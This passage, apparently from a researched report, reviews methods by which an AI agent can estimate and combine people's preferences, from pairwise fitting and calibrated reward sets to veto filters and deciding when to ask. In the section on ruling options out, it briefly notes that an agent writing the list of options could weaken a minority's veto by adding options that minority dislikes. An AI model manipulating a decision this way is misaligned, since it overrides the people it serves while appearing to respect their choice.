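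The proposed repair, the sign estimator, changes how the fitting procedure scores its predictions. The standard fit is fitted to match how often people choose each option. The sign estimator's result is the vector that puts the chosen option first in as many comparisons as possible. In effect, the result depends on which option the majority picks in each pair, and not on the size of the majority. In the example, the sign estimator recovers the ratio of ten to one.

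It does so because the example is symmetric. The method assumes that for anyone who values something more than average, someone else values it less by the same amount. Two equal groups always satisfy this. When this holds, the option the majority chooses in any pair also has the higher average utility. The groups of sixty and forty members choosing between a bicycle store and a ramp are not symmetric, and there the sign estimator does no better than the standard fit. With only two options, both methods follow the majority, and at a temperature of 50 both choose the bicycle store.

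The method also learns more slowly because it ignores the size of majorities. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving the error takes eight times as many answers.

In a test, Aouad and colleagues took 200 digital twins from the Twin-2K-500 dataset and had GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each was to prefer one chatbot answer to another, for 43,834 pairs. They fitted a vector to each twin and treated the average of these vectors as the truth. They then simulated comparisons from the twins and tried to recover that average. The sign estimator reduced the error from the standard fit's 63 degrees to 41, and the share of pairs on which the result disagreed with the true average from about 13% to just under 8%. The agreement formula would predict 35% and 23% disagreement, but these pairs were not spread evenly in all directions. Methods that first sorted the twins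 into two, three or five types also did worse than the sign estimator, even though they used information about which twin had made each comparison.

The twins' preferences were not symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from its assumption. But the twins resemble each other more than real people do, and the test recovered only the twins' preferences. The sign estimator's lead grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences between twins. A summary of the 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports better predictions on real human-feedback datasets.

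### Keeping several scores

Even a perfect average hides people's disagreements. An agent can instead keep several weighted scores, each representing a consistent point of view. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of options, the total weight of the scores that rank one option higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 80% of members want the quiet-hours rule, scores with 80% of the weight should rank it above the alternative.

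A few scores can come close to reproducing the population's split on each question, for the same reason that a small poll can. The preferences of 25 members drawn at random would reproduce the split on any question with a typical error of at most 10 percentage points, however large the membership. The researchers proved that the number of scores needed depends only on the accuracy wanted, and that extreme scores, which conflict with most people's preferences on most questions, can be removed with a limited loss of accuracy. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even if the exact split on every pair is known.

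Their practical method builds the set one score at a time:

1. Fit a reward model to the observed splits.
2. Work out, for each pair, the gap between the observed split and the one that the current set implies.
3. Fit another reward model to those gaps and add it to the set.
4. Recalculate all the weights, and return to step 2 until the gaps stop shrinking.

The training data must contain several people's answers to the same question. Many datasets record only the majority's answer, which discards the disagreement this method needs. The association's agent could ask ten members the same question instead of asking each of them a different one.

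Halpern and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, three with human answers and one with answers from other models. On average, between 63% and 84% of the answers to a question agreed with the majority. Two to four scores usually matched the splits on new questions better than any single score could, and the improvement tapered off at about six. The comparison treats a single score as if it put every answer on the majority's side, so it is 37 points off on a question that splits 63 to 37. But a single Bradley-Terry score also gives a probability, which may match some splits, so the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of using several scores.

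An agent can't learn from a calibrated set who holds which view, or even which views people hold. Suppose half the members rank three proposals A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each pair splits evenly. Each pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But B is everyone's second choice and nobody's favourite in the first population, while A is in the second. An agent looking for a compromise would need to know which population it has, and it can't learn this from pairwise comparisons. Halpern and colleagues suggest asking for rankings, or for a favourite from a list of three or more.

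In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe two uses for such a set of scores. A chatbot can offer several good answers when people legitimately disagree, or pick one of the scores at random for each request, so that its answers vary as the population's views do. Neither use settles what to do about a boiler that everyone shares, but the agent could at least see from the scores that members are divided.

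### A share for each favourite

An agent that chooses at random can try to give each option a probability equal to the share of members who like it best. It could do this by picking a random member and choosing her favourite, but it would need to know what that favourite is. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim for the same result using only comparisons pooled across members, in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (which appeared in 2026 as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*).

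As the example with three proposals shows, pooled comparisons limit these shares but don't determine them. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A to B, so if only 45% of members prefer A to B, A can be the favourite of at most 45%. An option's lowest percentage in any comparison is therefore an upper limit on its share. The method makes each option's probability proportional to this limit.

Suppose 450 members rank the proposals A, B, C, another 350 rank them B, C, A, and 200 rank them C, B, A.

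| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members whose favourite it is | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Worst result in a comparison | 45% | 55% | 20% |
| Probability under the method | 37.5% | 45.8% | 16.7% |
| Probability under RLHF or Nash learning | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The three limits add up to 120%. Dividing 1 by this total gives 0.83, and Kim and colleagues proved that every option gets at least this fraction of its true share. The agent can calculate this figure from the comparisons alone, so it can tell how far its probabilities might be from proportional. With only two options, the probabilities match the true shares exactly.

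Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. B beats both A and C, yet the method chooses B less than half the time, and one time in six it picks C, which loses to B by 80 to 20. Kim and colleagues proved that no method can both give every favourite a share of the choices and always choose an option that beats all the others. Their method has a setting that shifts it gradually from the first aim to the second.

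One experiment compared the new method with RLHF and Nash learning, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and 100,000 simulated comparisons. Despite their different guarantees, RLHF and Nash learning performed almost identically: people preferred the films they chose to a random film about 78% of the time. Both left the fans of some films with nothing. At its most proportional setting, the new method gave every film at least 49% of its fair share on average, but people preferred its choices to a random film only 60% of the time. In a test that trained a small language model, the new method was about as proportional as a common variant of RLHF on two topics and less proportional on a third. So far, the evidence for the method is mostly the mathematics and the film data.

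A lottery of this kind might suit the association's small, repeated choices, since each group would get its choice some of the time. The proportional voting rules rely less on chance to give minorities their share, but they require information about how each member would vote.

### What one comparison per person leaves open

Suppose each member makes one comparison, and the agent learns only that 62% picked the ramp. At least three quite different populations would produce this result.

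| Population | Advantage of the ramp in average utility | Members who prefer the bicycle store |
|---|---|---|
| 60% slightly prefer the store, 40% strongly prefer the ramp | 0.26 | 60% |
| Everyone slightly prefers the ramp | 0.10 | None |
| 60% slightly prefer the store, 40% slightly prefer the ramp but almost never make errors | −0.02 | 60% |

In the first two populations, everyone chooses with a temperature of 5. In the third, the 40% prefer the ramp by only 0.1 but choose with a temperature of 40, so they pick it 98% of the time, just as they would with a preference of 0.8 and a temperature of 5. The ramp is the better choice in the first two populations and the store in the third, but we couldn't tell the three apart even by collecting one answer each from a million more people.

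Asking everyone the same question twice helps here too. If the two answers are independent, about 53% of members would repeat their first answer in the second population, compared with 70% in the first and third. Answers to different questions can also help. In the population that Gölz and colleagues used for their proof, every comparison looks like a coin toss when taken alone. But if each member compared the special option with two others, 31% would pick it both times, whereas coin tosses would give 25%. To use this difference, the agent has to record which answers came from the same person, information that the common methods discard. Gölz and colleagues proved that their lower limit still applies to any method that gives an option no more than an equal share of the probability when it loses to every other option, even if each person makes several comparisons. RLHF and Nash learning are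 both such methods.

If all members have the same temperature, the agent could work out everyone's differences in utility from enough repeated comparisons by each member, and then choose the best option. But the first and third populations give identical answers however often the agent asks, because it can't tell from choices alone whether someone cares a lot or is merely consistent. To tell these populations apart, the agent needs other evidence, such as what members would give up to get the ramp, or how much they say it matters.

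## Ways an agent can use the estimate in a decision

When a choice comes up, an agent can predict how members would rank the options and count those rankings as votes. It can also train on the estimate of members' preferences, follow rules drawn from it, or use it to break ties, rule out options, or decide when to ask members. The effect of a mistake in the estimate depends on how the agent uses it.

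| Use of the estimate | What goes in | What comes out | How an error spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Comparisons between courses of action | An agent trained to score highly | Into every later action, most of all where the agent searches hardest |
| Written rules | Votes on proposed rules, or rankings of examples | A text the agent must follow | Into every case the rule covers, but people can read the rule and object |
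| Tie-breaker | Comparisons between types of case | A choice among options already judged equal | Only into ties, but always against the same people |
| Filter | Which options each person accepts, and how they rank them | A list of permitted options | Mainly into options close to the limit |
| Guide to asking | The chance that people want an action | A decision to act, ask or do nothing | Into actions the agent was wrongly sure about |

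### Training on the estimate

RLHF uses the estimate to train the agent. The agent then acts on the estimate in every situation, including those for which nobody compared options, and correcting a mistake requires retraining the agent.

An option can score highly because people would like it or because the score is wrong, and a wider search finds more options of both kinds. Suppose the association's agent badly overrates one in 1,000 possible repair jobs, so that these jobs look better than all the others. If it picks the best of ten quotes, it has about a 1% chance of choosing an overrated job. If it uses the same estimate to design the job itself, searching all 59,049 combinations of features, it will find about 59 overrated jobs and choose one of them.

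Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied training for agents that take many actions in a row. Their method works with named values, such as safety and comfort:

1. Each person compares pairs of action sequences, first on how well they serve each value and then on which they prefer overall.
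2. The method learns one score per value, which everyone shares. This assumes that people nearly agree on what counts as safe or comfortable.
3. It sorts people into groups and gives each group its own weights on the values.
4. It trains a policy, here a rule for choosing an action in any situation, to maximise each group's weighted score.
5. During training, it asks people to compare sequences that the agent has just produced, and corrects the scores, weights and groups.

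In one test, simulated firefighters had to put out a fire and rescue people. The 15 simulated people who judged the firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs in five different ways. The researchers compared the full method with an earlier version that learned the scores from a fixed set of comparisons, and with a rival method that also collected comparisons during training. The last column gives the largest shortfall from the best possible policy under any weighting.

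| Method | New comparisons predicted correctly | Largest loss of utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons only | 91.5% | 46.7 |
| Rival that asks during training | 92.2% | 1.2 |
| Full method | 96.8% | 0.2 |

The best policies scored about 4 to 7.5 on each value, so a loss of 46.7 means the agent behaved very badly. The scores it was trained on had predicted new comparisons almost as well as the rival's scores. But those comparisons resembled the ones used to learn the scores, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the scores did not carry over to the situations the trained agent encountered. An experiment with a simulated car showed a similar pattern. So before the association trained an agent on estimated preferences, it would need members' judgments of what the agent does, as well as evidence that the estimates predict old survey answers well.

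The evidence comes from two small simulated worlds, where people answered according to fixed weights. In the firefighter test, even the full method exactly matched one of the best policies for only 47% of its groups, though most of the others came close. The researchers say the method would have to ask fewer questions in real applications. A separate policy for each group would not help with a boiler that all the groups share.

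### Writing rules from public input

Developers can also turn the estimate into written rules. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, trains its models on a "constitution", a list of principles such as choosing the most respectful response. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they wrote one from public votes:

1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.
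2. Participants voted on at least 30 statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could then add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that this kind of training could not carry out.
3. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement.
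4. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, then merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions.

Multiplying the groups' support rates protects small groups. Suppose the association has opinion groups of 900 and 100 members, and 95% of the larger group but only 40% of the smaller one support a rule. Almost 90% of all members support it, but it scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, well below the study's cut-off of about 0.72. A rule with 85% support in both groups scores about 0.72. With 85% support in each of three groups, it would score 0.61, so the way the software divides people into groups affects which rules pass.

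The public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). Huang and colleagues found that about half the ideas overlapped. The public version emphasized impartiality and access for people with disabilities more, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes. Both models did about equally well in language and mathematics. People who chatted with both found them similarly helpful but slightly favoured the standard model on harmlessness. When both were asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the standard model declined to answer.

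On political survey questions, the public model's answers resembled those of every American political group slightly less than the standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, as principles about impartiality would lead it to do. People may want a chatbot to answer questions differently than they would themselves, so a model that imitates their opinions can still break the rules they would choose for it. The study did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

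OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) had about 1,000 people in 19 countries judge examples instead of rules. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time, though the model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, which may have raised the figure. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

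Researchers and a language model turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. In its internal review, OpenAI also considered questions it had not put to participants, such as whether a looser rule would make mass manipulation easier. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the ways of gathering public feedback that the company is investing in.

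Anthropic's participants stated which rules they wanted, whereas OpenAI inferred rules from its participants' rankings of examples and did not check the final proposals with them, so it could more easily misread what they wanted. Suppose the association's agent sees complaints about drilling at 7 am and infers a rule against any work before 9 am. That rule would also delay emergency plumbing. But members could read the rule and point out the mistake, which they couldn't do if it were hidden in the weights of a trained model.

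Both projects looked for views that people shared. Rules chosen this way give an agent little help with disputed decisions, because the selection leaves out statements that groups disagree on.

### Breaking ties

An agent can limit the influence of an estimate by using it only to break ties between options that are equal on other considerations. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested this on kidney exchanges. These programmes help patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them. One patient's donor gives to a second patient, whose own donor gives to the first or to someone further along a chain. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

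The researchers first asked 100 people which characteristics of patients ought to count. They chose age, health habits and general health from the answers. Then 289 other people compared eight types of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Everyone judged all 28 pairs. A 30-year-old who drank rarely and had no other major health problem won 94% of comparisons, while a 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission won 6.4%.

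The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry score for each type of patient. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the set of that size with the highest total score. They did not let scores override the number of transplants, because nobody in the survey had compared, say, two favoured patients with three less favoured ones.

In 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62% of patients got a match with or without the scores. Without the scores, the rate was about the same for every type of patient, but with them, the most favoured type got a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, mainly those where the patient had type O. The scores changed little for other patients because those patients usually got a match anyway.

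The size of the scores hardly mattered. The fitted scores ranged from 1 to 0.003, but nearly equal scores in the same order, from 1 to 0.993, produced almost the same matches. When the number of transplants is fixed, the algorithm mostly chooses between one patient and another, so the result depends on little more than their order. Tie-breaking is therefore less sensitive than pooled scores to errors about strength of preference. Mistakes in the order still matter, and they always hurt the same type of patient.

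A fixed order also hides disagreement. Some people in the survey preferred a heavy drinker to a light drinker of the same age and health, but an algorithm with one set of scores never picks the heavy drinker when the two compete for the same place. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same survey to estimate how the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary across the population. Her algorithm draws a new set of weights from this distribution whenever a patient and donor join the exchange. In simulations, patients matched this way ranked higher on average in the drawn preferences than patients matched using a single set of scores, and the number of transplants did not fall. This comparison favours her algorithm because Freedman judged the matches by the same drawn preferences the algorithm had used to choose them.

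Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. They recruited participants on an online job site, and say that a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and medical staff. The association's use of members' estimated preferences would depend largely on what its agent counts as a tie. If the agent treats painters' quotes within £10 of each other as equal, those preferences will rarely decide a contract, but if it allows a difference of £1,000, they may decide most of them.

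### Ruling options out

An agent can use the estimate to remove unacceptable options, then choose among the rest on other grounds. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of such filters, which they call collective consent. Each person ranks the options and says which ones they accept. The filter may let through any number of options, including all or none. It can remove an option because too few people accept it, because it is especially bad for a minority, or because a clearly better option exists.

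Suppose the association's agent has to choose a start time for noisy repairs. Of the 1,000 members, 300 work at night and rank the possible times, from best to worst, as 8 pm, 5 pm, 2 pm, 10 am and 7 am.

| Start time | Members who accept it | Night workers who accept it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 am | 700 | 0 | Night workers block it |
| 10 am | 700 | 0 | Night workers block it |
| 2 pm | 800 | 100 | Drops out because everyone accepts 5 pm |
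| 5 pm | 1,000 | 300 | Stays |
| 8 pm | 350 | 300 | Too few members accept it |

The first test is an approval threshold, here half the members. It removes 8 pm, while 7 am and 10 am pass easily. But a count of approvals doesn't show whether, for example, the 300 objectors each have a different minor complaint or are all losing sleep.

The second test therefore gives a veto to groups that share a strong objection. A group can block an option that none of its members accept if

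share of options that the whole group prefers to it + group's share of the population > 100%

The night workers all prefer four of the five times (80%) to 7 am. Adding their 30% share gives 110%, so they can block 7 am. They prefer only three of the times (60%) to 10 am, which gives 90%, so 10 am would pass by this formula.

Dong and colleagues favour a version that divides the group's size by the number of people who accept the option instead of by the whole population. Since 700 members accept 10 am, the night workers count for 300/700, or 43%, and 60% + 43% is enough to block that option. A group of 100 facing 900 supporters counts for 11% instead of 10%, a much smaller gain. This version also has a majority threshold, since it removes any option that more than half the members reject.

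The third test removes options that are clearly worse than another. If everyone accepts the same option or options, the test keeps only those. Otherwise, it compares options in pairs and keeps the smallest set in which every option beats every option outside the set. In each comparison, people support an option if they accept it and reject the other, or if they reject both but dislike it less. The test can remove a very popular option. For example, if everyone accepted 5 pm but one member rejected 2 pm, the test would remove 2 pm even if the other 999 members liked it best.

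Dong and colleagues applied several filters to five datasets, including judgments of AI answers, political surveys and kidney allocation. In one dataset, people ranked four AI answers to an ethical prompt in each of 319 cases. In 50 of these cases, a simple majority threshold let through answers that a minority could have blocked under the basic formula. In 52 cases, the basic veto alone let through answers that most people rejected. The approval-weighted version did neither in any dataset. In 175 cases there was an answer that everyone accepted, but in at least 132 of them, filters without the third test also let through answers that not everyone accepted.

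These results show that the three tests can give different answers on realistic data. They don't show whether people would be satisfied with what passes, since the researchers measured only whether each filter met their own principles. For the kidney and Moral Machine data, the researchers also computed what each person accepts from that person's preference vector.

The theory assumes that people report their views truthfully. If the agent uses predicted approvals instead, a few errors can remove a veto, and even a correct prediction is not consent. The night workers need at least 286 objectors to block 10 am, so they lose that veto if the agent wrongly predicts that 15 of the 300 accept the time. Such errors are plausible with digital twins, whose answers usually vary less than people's. The veto on 7 am would hold even with more than 130 such errors.

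Whether a group can block an option also depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the agent added 6 am, which the night workers like even less than 10 am. They would still prefer three times to 10 am, but three is only 50% of six options, down from 60% of five. Since 50% + 43% is less than 100%, they could no longer block 10 am. An agent that writes the list could therefore weaken a minority's veto by adding options the minority likes even less than the one it wants to block.

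### Deciding when to ask

An agent can also use the estimate only to decide whether it needs to ask. Suppose it could send a plumber into a member's flat while she is out. With illustrative numbers, the visit is worth 10 points to her if she wants it and costs her 60 if she doesn't. Asking first costs 1 point in delay and bother. If the probability that she wants the visit is p, the expected results are:

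- Acting without asking: 10p − 60(1 − p)
- Asking, then acting only if she agrees: 10p − 1
- Doing nothing: 0

| Chance that she wants it | Act | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −56.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 50% | −25.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.3 | 8.9 | 0 |

Asking is better than doing nothing if the chance that the person wants the act is above 10%, and better than acting without asking unless that chance is at least 98.3%. The 10 points for a wanted act don't affect the 98.3% threshold because the agent also gets them if it asks first. The agent should act without asking only if the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the points lost from an unwanted act, is less than the points lost by asking.

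Few of the methods for predicting individual choices are close to 98.3% accurate. The food charity's models, for example, got about 90% of comparisons right. At that accuracy, an agent should act without asking only if a mistake would be less than ten times as bad as asking a question. That may be true of a mistake about a light bulb in the hallway, but not of one about letting a stranger into someone's flat. Some predictions are more likely to be right than the average, but this helps the agent only if it can tell which ones.

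An agent can use its estimates to decide whether to act or ask if they are calibrated, meaning that when it is 99% sure, it is right 99% of the time. Suppose it earns 10 points for a correct action, loses 60 for a wrong one, and earns 8 for asking. If it is 99% sure in each of 100 cases but right in only 90, it expects to earn 930 points by acting and actually earns 300, when asking would have earned 800. It never asks in these cases, because it uses its mistaken confidence to calculate that acting will earn more.

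The agent can check its accuracy by asking in some of the cases where it feels sure. If it is right 99% of the time, the chance that its action would be unwanted in 3 or more of 50 randomly chosen cases is only 1.4%. If it is right 90% of the time, the chance is 89%. A well-calibrated agent would lose about 20 points in total by asking the 50 questions. Telling 99% accuracy from 98%, which fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, would take far more answers, roughly a thousand.

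For a decision that affects the whole association, the best step also depends on whether the agent's uncertainty comes from spread or from estimation error. Suppose the quiet-hours rule, with its estimate of 0.8, gains 10 points for each member who wants it and loses 60 for each member who doesn't. The agent could offer a compromise that exempts anyone who objects. Exempt members would gain and lose nothing, while supporters would gain 7 points instead of 10 because the building would be less quiet. The table gives the expected points per member.

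| | Spread: 800 want it, 200 don't | Estimation error: 80% chance that all want it, 20% that none do |
|---|---|---|
| Impose the rule | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask ten members, then decide whether to impose it | about 0 | about 8.0 |
| Adopt it with exemptions | 5.6 | 5.6 |

If the figure of 0.8 reflects estimation error, the agent's best choice is to ask ten members. If it reflects spread among the members, asking them adds almost nothing, and the exemption is best. If no exemption is possible, the agent should drop the rule, which a veto by the 200 would also require. So to choose well, the agent needs to know how many members are likely to object and how sure it is of that number, as well as the 0.8 figure.

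## Why choices and survey answers do not settle what people want

An agent can check its predictions by asking some members of the population what they want or watching what they do, but both checks can mislead it. Survey answers depend on the wording of the questions and how much thought people gave them, and behaviour depends on people's habits and mistakes as well as their wishes.

### Opposite preferences behind the same behaviour

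A tenant turns her heating up on cold days and down on warm ones. At least four explanations fit everything she does:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What an agent running her heating should do |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | She picks the best setting for her aim | Keep the flat comfortable |
| Discomfort | She always picks the worst setting for her aim | Make the flat uncomfortable |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit | Anything |
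| To turn the dial exactly as she does | She does what she enjoys at that moment | Leave the dial to her |

All four make the same predictions for every day of the year, so the agent would learn nothing more by watching her for another winter. This is an identification problem, meaning that several answers fit the data and more data of the same kind can't narrow them down.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behaviour alone doesn't determine her preferences. They describe a person by her preferences and a "planner", the process that turns preferences into actions, mistakes included. Any preferences are compatible with any behaviour, because one can assume a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. So even an agent that knew exactly how she would act in every situation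 couldn't rule out any preferences. Whatever the agent did next, its loss would be at least half the largest loss possible under some preferences that fit the evidence.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the preferences and the planner. By this measure, the explanation that the tenant wants discomfort and always chooses badly is about as simple as the explanation that she wants comfort and chooses well, since the two programs differ by little more than two minus signs. Explaining her behaviour as habit, or as a love of turning the dial, is simpler still. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce her behaviour, and these two do almost nothing else. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they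 are. The researchers argue, without a full proof, that this makes it longer, so choosing the simplest explanation would favour the empty ones.

Their result assumes a programming language in which steps such as adding a minus sign take little code. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program, but they would need to know that explanation already.

They also give an example in which both explanations are plausible. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one of the 990 hands he could have would beat it, but he is betting confidently. She calls his bet, which is consistent with two opposite aims. She may want to win money, and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confident betting that he has the better hand.

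An observer could probably find out which it is by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. But the observer would be assuming she understands the game and acts sensibly on what she knows. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people can infer what others want only because they share assumptions like these, which they did not learn from behaviour alone.

### What modest assumptions can recover

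An agent can partly infer what people want by assuming something about their mistakes. Suppose the association once held a ballot on two cleaning contracts that differed only in price. The more expensive one came first on the list, and 30% of members chose it. If nobody wants to pay more for the same service, about 30% of members tick the first box without reading.

On a later ballot, 600 of 1,000 members choose painter A, who is listed first, over painter B. If 300 members ticked the first box without reading, the other 700 chose B by 400 to 300. The agent should then hire B, provided that members who didn't read the ballot have similar tastes to those who did. The agent is also assuming that members read this ballot as carefully as the earlier one. If they cared more about the painting and only 100 ticked the first box without reading, the rest preferred A by 500 to 400.

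Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested assumptions like these on 12 kinds of simulated people. Each moved around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some chose perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged risks or gave in to nearby temptations. Half the kinds also made random errors. The researchers used a neural network to infer the simulated people's aims, then measured how much of the possible reward an agent would collect by pursuing those aims.

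| Assumption about the simulated people | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| They choose perfectly | 67% |
| They choose well, with random errors | 80% |
| They have some consistent bias, but choose nearly perfectly | 86% |
| They have some consistent bias, and their aims in other tasks are known | 90% |
| They have some consistent bias, and nothing more | 3% |

The version with the fewest assumptions learned almost nothing about what the simulated people wanted, yet it predicted their behaviour best. In new grids, it predicted 72% of the perfect choosers' moves, while the version that started from near-perfect choice predicted 64%. An agent that forecasts members' behaviour accurately may therefore be wrong about what they want.

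Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because the neural network planned imprecisely. For people who chose perfectly, it recovered about 87% of the reward, compared with 98% for an exact method.

An agent that misunderstands why people make mistakes can draw the wrong conclusions about what they want. For example, a student who expects a paper to take two weeks may start a month early and still miss the deadline. An agent that took her late nights as a sign that she enjoys writing the paper might delete her draft so that she could write it again. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which treating consistent biases as random errors sometimes gave worse estimates than ignoring the behaviour altogether. Knowing the type of bias helped even when the agent was slightly wrong about its strength.

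Mistakes can even help reveal what people want. In one example from Chan and colleagues, a sensible driver merges the same way whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, so an agent that knows she is short-sighted can tell whether she likes speed. Chan and colleagues used simulations because researchers have no independent record of real people's true preferences to check against.

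Economists have found similar partial solutions. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) models how attention distorts choice. In a simulation with five options, the model recovered, on average, between five and seven of the ten pairwise preferences. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) studies people whose choices come from two conflicting mental systems, and shows that a researcher who already knows their best option can uniquely recover their preferences.

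Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more general assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Under this assumption, mistakes that save effort are more likely than mistakes that don't, and a choice made after long thought is stronger evidence of what someone wants than a hasty one. They say this may avoid the problem that simplicity does not solve. It would at least rule out the tenant who carefully works out the worst setting every day, since that takes as much effort as finding the best one.

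### When engagement and stated wishes diverge

Social media companies face this problem when they decide what to show people. They commonly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent looking, and so treat attention as evidence of what users want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted:

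1. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023.
2. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed.
3. Users saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They also described the author's emotions and their own.

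The table shows how the tweets from the engagement ranking differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the user | +0.27 |
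| Happiness felt by the user | +0.12 |
| User's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |

A difference of 0.06 is very small. If the ratings followed a normal curve, a random tweet from the engagement ranking would be rated higher than a random one from the newest tweets about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45%. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. An association agent that took replies as a sign of interest might similarly learn to send members news of their neighbours' quarrels.

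Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by stated wishes, taking the ten that each user most wanted to see from a set of about 20. This selection had less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a lot and users did not see more tweets from their own side.

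The study covers one platform in early 2023, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. There were only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so the study also can't show what users would choose from everything on the site.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of them. The researchers also checked 50 of the participants' conversations with chatbots. Twelve contained factual claims, nine of those had at least one error, and in two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, and the users may not have noticed the mistakes. But a company that trained on those choices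 would reward false answers that the users might well have rejected had they known.

Some disagreement between choices and statements could also be random. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) develops tests of whether stable preferences and unbiased errors could explain why people's choices between options seem to conflict with the values they put on those options. If a member's choices and her survey answers each reflect her real preference 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the two will disagree 32% of the time even though she never changes her mind. Such errors could easily explain one member's apparent inconsistency, but they largely cancel out over thousands of ratings, so they are a poor explanation for users' low opinion of the political tweets.

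### Errors in stated answers

The agent cannot always trust what members say over what they do, because even honest answers can be wrong or can depend on things unrelated to the question. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. They also cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer.

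What people want can also depend on when they are asked. Shah and colleagues give the example of choosing between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Most people prefer to wait the extra day for the larger sum, but when the 30 days are up, some take the $100. Similarly, members might vote in March for a long, cheap repair in June and regret it once the drilling starts. The agent would then have two sincere answers from the same people and would need a reason to prefer one.

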